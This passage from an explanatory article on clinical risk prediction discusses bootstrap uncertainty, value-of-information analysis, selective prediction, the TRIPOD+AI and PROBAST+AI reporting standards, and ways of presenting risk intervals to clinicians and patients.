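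A likely cause is overfitting, which makes low estimates too low. Each bootstrap model is fitted to a resample of an already imperfect sample, which exaggerates the weights again. If overfitting is the cause, the bootstrap mean moves the man's estimate in the wrong direction. Statisticians often use the bootstrap to correct this kind of bias, assuming that the original model differs from the truth as the bootstrap models differ from the original model. The bootstrap median is 0.18 lower than the original estimate on the linear predictor scale. Adding 0.18 to the original estimate, instead of subtracting it, gives a risk of about 0.060, so the same bootstrap results can support either decision.

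*Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives an argument for treating a bootstrap distribution as a Bayesian posterior. It relies on the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every training patient a random weight instead of resampling patients. Each refitted model is then a random draw from a posterior with a non-informative prior, and the ordinary bootstrap usually gives very similar results. But this prior assumes, in effect, that the population contains only the combinations of predictors and outcomes that occurred in the sample. That assumption may do little harm with thousands of patients, but it is hard to believe with a few dozen events and ten predictors. In that case, the bootstrap mean deserves less trust than the mean from a Bayesian model with a carefully chosen prior.

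The disagreement matters little for this man. At a threshold of 5%, a biopsy has a net benefit of −0.003 if his true risk is 0.047 and 0.011 if it is 0.060. Either choice is defensible, and his own feelings about biopsies could reasonably decide it.

### The value of information for a whole model

The same calculation, averaged over all patients, shows how much a model's estimation uncertainty costs. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, who wrote *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, call the result the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

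EVPI = expected net benefit of the correct model − highest expected net benefit available now

The correct model gives everyone their true risk for the chosen predictors. The options available now are using the developed model, treating everyone and treating no one. Because nobody knows the correct model, the researchers assume in turn that each of 1,000 bootstrap models is correct. They calculate the net benefit of every option under each assumption, then average the results.

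They tried this on 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, 6.7% of whom had died, with a lasso regression and a threshold of 2% for more aggressive treatment:

| Strategy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.0478 |
| Use the model | 0.0484 |
| Use the correct model | 0.0489 |

The EVPI is 0.0489 − 0.0484 = 0.0005, equivalent to five more correctly treated patients per 10,000. This loss is small even though the model's individual estimates are quite uncertain, because most errors do not move a patient across the threshold, and those that do often involve patients for whom treatment makes little difference.

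However, the loss is large compared with the model's benefit. The model adds only 0.0006 to the net benefit of treating everyone, and the correct model would add 87% more. There was a 27% probability that treating everyone was better than using the model. With all 40,830 patients, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) fell below 0.00001.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest that developers should hesitate to move on to validation if the EVPI is about as large as the model's own gain. The total value of further research also depends on how many people the decision affects. If 100,000 patients a year face this choice, an EVPI of 0.0005 is equivalent to 50 correctly treated patients a year.

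A related measure, the expected value of sample information, gives the expected gain from a study of a particular size. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) applies it to model development. In their simulation framework for sample size, Riley and colleagues use a relative version, which expresses the model's net benefit as a percentage of the true model's. They suggest aiming for a 90% chance that this percentage is at least 90%. This target can be too easy to meet. The GUSTO-I model trained on 1,000 patients reaches 99% of the maximum net benefit, mainly because treating everyone already reaches 98%. The model achieves only a little more than half of the possible gain over treating everyone.

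These calculations assume that the model has the right form and that the bootstrap models represent the plausible truths, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues advise caution with machine learning. The EVPI also does not account for differences between the development data and the patients the model will be used for. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to external validation, which assesses whether an existing model is worth using in a new population.

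### Withholding a prediction

A calculator could also withhold a risk estimate that is too uncertain and leave the decision to the doctor. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes a simple rule for yes-or-no predictions. The penalty is 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one and α for withholding the prediction, so the calculator should withhold a prediction whenever the probability of a mistake is greater than α. With α = 0.2, it would predict "no event" for a patient with a 10% risk and withhold its prediction for a patient with a 35% risk.

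This rule does not distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It withholds a prediction of 35% even if the risk is known exactly, although a doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% could easily use that figure. It also counts a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. Other rules use epistemic uncertainty alone. As a starting point, Barreñada and colleagues suggest withholding estimates with an effective sample size below 10.

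Withholding the least certain predictions makes the remaining ones more accurate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 966 of 1,000 test images correctly (96.6%). The researchers' rule withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were wrong, and accuracy among the rest was 97.8%. But the model still gave 22 wrong answers without warning. In *Continuous noninvasive blood gas estimation in critically ill pediatric patients*, withholding the most uncertain estimates improved accuracy, but withholding the same share at random did not.

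Using only high-confidence predictions leaves some patients without one. *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk* combined 28 models to predict infections in people with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, and used the agreement between the models as a measure of confidence. Among the 261 patients with high-confidence predictions, the hazard ratio was 7.3, meaning that the event rate was about seven times as high in patients the model flagged as in the others. Among the 385 with low-confidence predictions, the hazard ratio was 2.1. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in reliability, because models tend to agree about patients with very high or very low risks, who are the easiest to tell apart. A hospital that used only the high-confidence predictions would have none for 60% of its patients.

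Those patients may also come mostly from one group. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI* tested a model that distinguishes one kind of brain tumour from others in 35 patients. Withholding 12 predictions raised accuracy from 86% to 95.5%, but the model then gave no answer for 10 of the 18 patients with other tumours, compared with 2 of the 17 with adamantinomatous craniopharyngioma. In the kidney injury example, a rule based on interval width would similarly exclude more patients from ethnic minorities, because their intervals were wider.

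Whether these patients are worse off depends on how well doctors decide without the model. Simulations usually assume that a doctor who sees no prediction will do as well as one who has never used the model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. Patients could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the model predicted each condition separately.

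Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of two groups. The first saw all the model's predictions, and the second saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The message also replaced a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect rule for deferring. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw the message.

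| | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or paid more attention to conditions with a visible prediction. The false negative rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test this difference formally.

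The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real rule based on uncertainty would fail to withhold many wrong predictions and would withhold more correct ones, so it would probably help less. The cases without the model always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the decline in later cases. The overall difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

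Language models often answer when a doctor would not. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a clinician would have deferred, asked for more information or ordered tests on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The models abstained on only 5 of those 38. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information about the patient from passing the case to a clinician, which a single "abstain" option combines. The distinction also matters for risk estimates. If a blood test result is missing, it makes sense to ask for it, but more information about the patient will not make up for training data that contained few similar patients.

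### Benefit to the population and uncertainty for the patient

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness for the population is enough to justify using it, even if its individual estimates are very uncertain. In their ovarian tumour study, the models were useful on average at every sample size, although about a tenth of them typically disagreed with the majority about whether to refer a particular woman. A model can improve outcomes overall without estimating anyone's risk precisely, if it sends more of the right patients for treatment than the existing policy does.

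Vickers and colleagues warn against demanding too much certainty before adopting a model. They describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model tested on 600 men who would all have a biopsy under current practice. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for doing a biopsy on everyone. The difference of 0.01 is equivalent to doing nine fewer biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. This difference is not quite statistically significant, and a study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of showing significance at this threshold. At a threshold of 7.5%, it would need about 12,000 men. In the meantime, doctors would continue to do biopsies that the best available evidence suggests are unnecessary. Vickers and colleagues would use the model now, and collect more data if the interval for net benefit included substantial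 harm.

The population argument is weaker when two equally useful models would treat the same patient differently. In the invented population of 400 from the first section, with risk factors A and B, suppose the threshold is 20%, so that each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive. A model that uses only A treats the 200 people with A, 60 of whom would have the event, so its net benefit is (60 − 140/4)/400 = 0.0625. A model that uses only B has the same net benefit. Either model is well worth using, since treating everyone has a net benefit of zero. But switching from one model to the other changes the treatment of 200 people, half of the population.

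Here the models disagree because each leaves out a factor that the doctor could use. With a model that includes both factors, the doctor would treat only the 100 people who have both, for a net benefit of (45 − 55/4)/400 = 0.078. People with just one factor have a 15% risk and are better off without treatment, so using either of the simpler models would mean treating 100 people unnecessarily.

When two models use the same predictors and differ only in their training samples or random seeds, no missing fact about the patient explains why their estimates differ. The developers can average the models, but some patients will still receive a treatment that they would not have received under an equally good model. The benefit to the population justifies using one of the models rather than none, but it gives a patient no reason to prefer one model's estimate to the other's. Barreñada and colleagues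 conclude that models should inform decisions rather than dictate them, and that doctors should consider the uncertainty when discussing treatment with patients.

Average benefit can also hide harm to a particular group. If a model raises net benefit by 0.01 for 90% of patients and lowers it by 0.03 for the other 10%, the average gain is still 0.006. Researchers can detect the harm only by calculating net benefit for each group separately, but the groups with the most uncertain estimates often have too few patients for a precise answer.

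## Reporting uncertainty to reviewers, clinicians and patients

Riley and colleagues want developers to quantify the uncertainty in individual estimates for every clinical prediction model, but do not want doctors to show it to every patient by default. Journal reviewers, guideline committees and regulators judge a model before patients depend on it, and need to know how uncertain its estimates are across everyone it is meant for. A clinician needs to know whether one estimate is precise enough for the decision at hand. A patient may want to know how far to trust the estimate, or may not want to hear about its uncertainty at all.

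### What authors have to report

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. It has 27 main items with 52 subitems (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*), and none of them covers the uncertainty of individual risk estimates. Under item 23a, researchers should report confidence intervals, but only for measures of performance such as the c-statistic. They could satisfy this item by reporting a narrow confidence interval for the c-statistic, even if individual estimates were as unstable as in the sample of 500 GUSTO-I patients.

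Individual uncertainty comes up only in a supplement, the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), which explains each item in more detail:

| Item | Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| 12c | How they built the model | Any methods they used to examine stability, including the stability of individual predictions |
| 15 | The model's output | How they calculated uncertainty intervals for individuals, if they presented any |
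| 23a | Performance results | Any examination of stability, such as how much individual predictions varied across bootstrap models |

All three apply only to authors who have already examined individual uncertainty, so a team that never looked at it can follow the whole checklist without mentioning it. Thomassen and colleagues are therefore right that the guideline mentions reporting individual uncertainty but does not require it. Collins and colleagues describe their items as a minimum, so journals and authors can go further.

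Two other items concern applicability and model uncertainty. Under item 12d, authors should describe whether and how they handled differences between hospitals or countries. The expanded guidance on item 22 adds that authors who developed several models should say how others can obtain all of them. If the models are available, a reader can enter the same patient's data into each one and see how much the risk estimates differ, which is part of the model uncertainty.

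Until a full explanatory paper for TRIPOD+AI is published, the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines, directs authors to the one for the 2015 version.

### How reviewers and regulators judge a model

TRIPOD+AI covers only whether authors have described their work fully. To judge the quality of the work, reviewers can use a companion tool, *PROBAST+AI*, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) developed through three rounds of expert surveys and a consensus meeting. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it, but none about how uncertain individual estimates are.

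The questions about model development that relate most closely to uncertainty in individual risk estimates are whether the sample size was reasonable and whether the developers used methods to deal with overfitting. For testing, reviewers consider whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit, which are all measures for groups.

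In the kidney injury example, a reviewer could fairly call a sample of 795 patients reasonable, even though the intervals for Asian patients are wide. Moons and colleagues consider their questions the essential minimum and let reviewers assess other aspects, so a reviewer could also ask for the interval widths in each group.

Reviewers also need to know where to record unstable estimates. Riley and colleagues propose flagging a model with very uncertain estimates as having a high risk of bias, especially if nobody has tested it well in new data. PROBAST+AI, published a month later with several of the same authors, limits "risk of bias" to systematic error in the reported performance. A large study of new patients can measure a model's c-statistic and calibration without bias even if its individual estimates are unstable. The tool has a separate "quality" rating for model development, and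 unstable estimates fit better there. A guideline committee that read only the risk of bias rating could miss them.

Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators also use the tool when a company applies to sell prediction software as a medical device. The FDA, which regulates such devices in the United States, issued draft guidance in January 2025 on what companies should document when they apply to market a device with AI functions, and on how they should design, deploy and maintain it. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

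In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Uncertainty in individual risk estimates matters for all three, because a generative model can give a different estimate for the same patient each time a doctor runs it.

Many prediction models never go through regulatory review. Moons and colleagues call their use "largely unregulated and non-standardised". When researchers publish a calculator in a journal and put it online, peer reviewers and guideline committees may be the only outsiders who check it.

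### What a developer has to release

Reviewers usually cannot calculate uncertainty intervals for individual risks, because most published models let users obtain only a single risk estimate. Riley and colleagues say developers could change this by releasing the covariance matrix of the weights, the saved bootstrap models, or the training data with the code.

The covariance matrix is the smallest. A regression with k weights, including the constant, has k(k + 1)/2 different variances and covariances. This gives 10 numbers for the foot ulcer model (k = 4), 435 for the GUSTO-I model (k = 29), and 7,140 for the planned pregnancy model (k = 119). The largest matrix would not fit in a printed table but would make a very small file.

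A hospital with the foot ulcer matrix could calculate an interval for any patient. For someone with a missing pulse and a previous ulcer, the linear predictor is −3.81 + 0.70 + 1.95 = −1.16, which is a risk of 24%. Its variance is

0.131 + 0.184 + 0.221 + 2 × (−0.073 − 0.042 + 0.000) = 0.306

so the standard error is 0.55, and the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 48%. This method is reliable only for regressions without penalties, in which the developers chose the predictors in advance.

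For other models, developers can release the bootstrap models, which Thomassen and colleagues suggest reducing to the information needed to make a prediction. Storage is rarely an obstacle. The larger network in Miller and Blume's simulation had 33,841 weights, so 200 copies would take roughly 27 megabytes. For an image network with 19.5 million weights, 200 copies would take about 16 gigabytes, but training them would be much harder than storing them.

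The data and code are the most useful of the three. With them, other researchers could repeat the whole development process and try different modelling choices, which neither the matrix nor the bootstrap models allow. But patient records are often impossible to share.

TRIPOD+AI does not require developers to release any of this. Item 22 covers the details that others need to make predictions for new patients, and an online service that returns one number would satisfy it. Items 18e and 18f cover only whether the data and code are available. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* adds that authors who cannot share their data should explain why, and should not use platitudes such as "Data available upon reasonable request" without stating the conditions.

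Most calculators still don't display intervals. Riley and colleagues write that developers generally ignore the uncertainty around risk estimates. They describe practice as inconsistent, citing a 2019 review of online cancer prognosis tools by Harrison, Han and colleagues. The two head injury calculators, CRASH and IMPACT, differ in whether they display intervals, even though the formula would be simple for both.

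### What clinicians need to see

Riley and colleagues suggest building the interval into the website, app or hospital system that calculates the risk. The doctor can then answer a patient who asks how sure the estimate is, without raising the subject with everyone. A doctor who sees that an estimate is very uncertain can also rely more on other information, or decide with the patient not to use the model.

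The display should make clear what the interval covers. CRASH labels its range a confidence interval, which a doctor could easily mistake for the full uncertainty about the patient's risk. The range leaves out disagreements between models, such as the gap between CRASH and IMPACT. A label such as "range supported by the trial data, if this equation is right for your patient" would be longer but harder to misread.

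Clinicians may respond to information about uncertainty in ways designers do not expect. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more of the treatments patients needed when they saw a message that the model was deferring to them. The message did not show how large the uncertainty was, so an interval might work better or worse. But the result is a good reason to test a display with the clinicians who will use it, including those new to such tools, before a hospital adopts it.

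### What patients want to know

Riley and colleagues discussed uncertainty in individual predictions with groups of patients and members of the public who advise researchers. Groups consulted during STANDING Together, a project on diversity in health data, said they would generally want to know the uncertainty in their own prediction to help them choose between options. Another group, for people affected by the bone cancer Ewing sarcoma, wanted doctors to include uncertainty intervals when explaining treatment choices.

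One member of the cancer group recalled a consultant giving someone close to them a "70% chance of survival", and now wonders how reliable that figure was. The member thought that an interval might have led to different treatment, and would have helped the family weigh the treatment's benefits against its side effects. The member called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients that predictions are uncertain, but accepted that some patients would not want the details, and that the details might not matter when only one treatment is available.

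How much this family would have learned from an interval depends on how much data the 70% was based on. If the estimate had an effective sample size of 50, the 95% interval would run from about 56% to 81%. With an effective sample size of 500, it would run from 66% to 74%. To judge which treatment is better, the family would need to know how much survival differs between the treatments and how uncertain that difference is, which neither interval shows. The intervals around both survival rates can be wide even when a randomised trial has shown fairly precisely how much better one treatment is.

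These consultations establish that some patients want to hear about the uncertainty in their predictions and feel let down if they don't, which is enough to justify having the information ready. Thomassen and colleagues go too far in citing them as a finding that patients generally want it. The article does not report how many people took part or how many disagreed, and people who volunteer to advise researchers are probably more interested in statistics than most patients. People may also want something different when they are ill and frightened from what they want in a meeting.

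According to Riley and colleagues, the international standards for patient decision aids, the leaflets and online tools that help people choose between treatments, advise care in presenting the uncertainty of risk estimates, because uncertainty may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand" and there is no agreed best way to communicate it. An older review by Politi and colleagues concluded that patients' and doctors' reactions to uncertainty may depend on their personal characteristics and values, and on how it is explained to them.

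Critics worry that intervals will make patients more anxious and less trusting. Riley and colleagues hope for the opposite, since a patient who hears that an estimate is precise and well calibrated may trust it more, worry less and follow the treatment plan more closely. This argument doesn't cover wide intervals, which may well make patients trust the number less, but that is a harm only if the number deserved their trust. Anxiety is a more serious objection, because a patient with only one reasonable treatment would bear it without getting a better decision.

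### One result in five formats

For the 54-year-old with a head injury, the CRASH model estimates a 59% risk of an unfavourable outcome at six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The doctor would probably be speaking to the family and could present this result in several ways.

| Format | What the doctor could say |
|---|---|
| Single number | "Out of 100 patients like this, we would expect about 59 to die or be left severely disabled." |
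| Interval | "Our best estimate is 59 out of 100, but the research would also fit a figure as low as 48 or as high as 69." |
| Distribution | "Our best estimate is 59 out of 100. These five figures are about equally plausible: 52, 56, 59, 62 and 66." |
| Similar patients | "Our best estimate is 59 out of 100. It is about as precise as if doctors had followed 77 patients just like this one." |
| Words | "A bad outcome is probably more likely than a good one, but we can't be sure how much more likely." |

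The wording is illustrative. Riley and colleagues call for more research on how to communicate uncertainty, and Thomassen and colleagues call for more on how to communicate effective sample sizes, so this comparison covers only what each format contains and how a listener could misread it.

The interval is concise and familiar to doctors, but it doesn't show that values near the middle are more plausible than values near the ends. About half of this patient's uncertainty distribution lies between 55% and 63%. Doctors should also avoid presenting the interval as a range for the number of bad outcomes among 100 such patients. That number would usually be between about 44 and 74.

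The five figures in the distribution format are the middle values of five equally likely parts of the uncertainty distribution, assuming normal errors in the linear predictor. They show where the plausible risks are concentrated, and a graph could do the same with more points. A clinician can also use the distribution to judge whether a bad outcome is more likely than not. About 94% of the distribution lies above 50%, so the trial data strongly suggest that it is, if the equation is right. Five percentages may be too many for a worried family.

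The main attraction of reporting a number of similar patients is that people can understand it without an explanation of intervals. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction "is effectively based on" a certain number of people with similar characteristics. A family could take this to mean that the researchers found 77 patients who matched their relative, but 77 is the effective sample size, a measure of precision from a trial of 10,008 people. The wording makes no sense when the effective sample size is larger than the whole study.

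A patient told only "77 people" would also not know that the same number gives a different interval when the risk is low. With 77 similar patients, an estimated risk of 2% would have an interval from about 0.4% to 9%.

Words are the easiest format to follow, and they may be enough for a family with no choice to make. But they leave out the size of the uncertainty, so the same sentence could also describe an interval from 40% to 80%. If the family had to decide about an operation, the doctor could start with words and then offer the numbers to anyone who wanted them.
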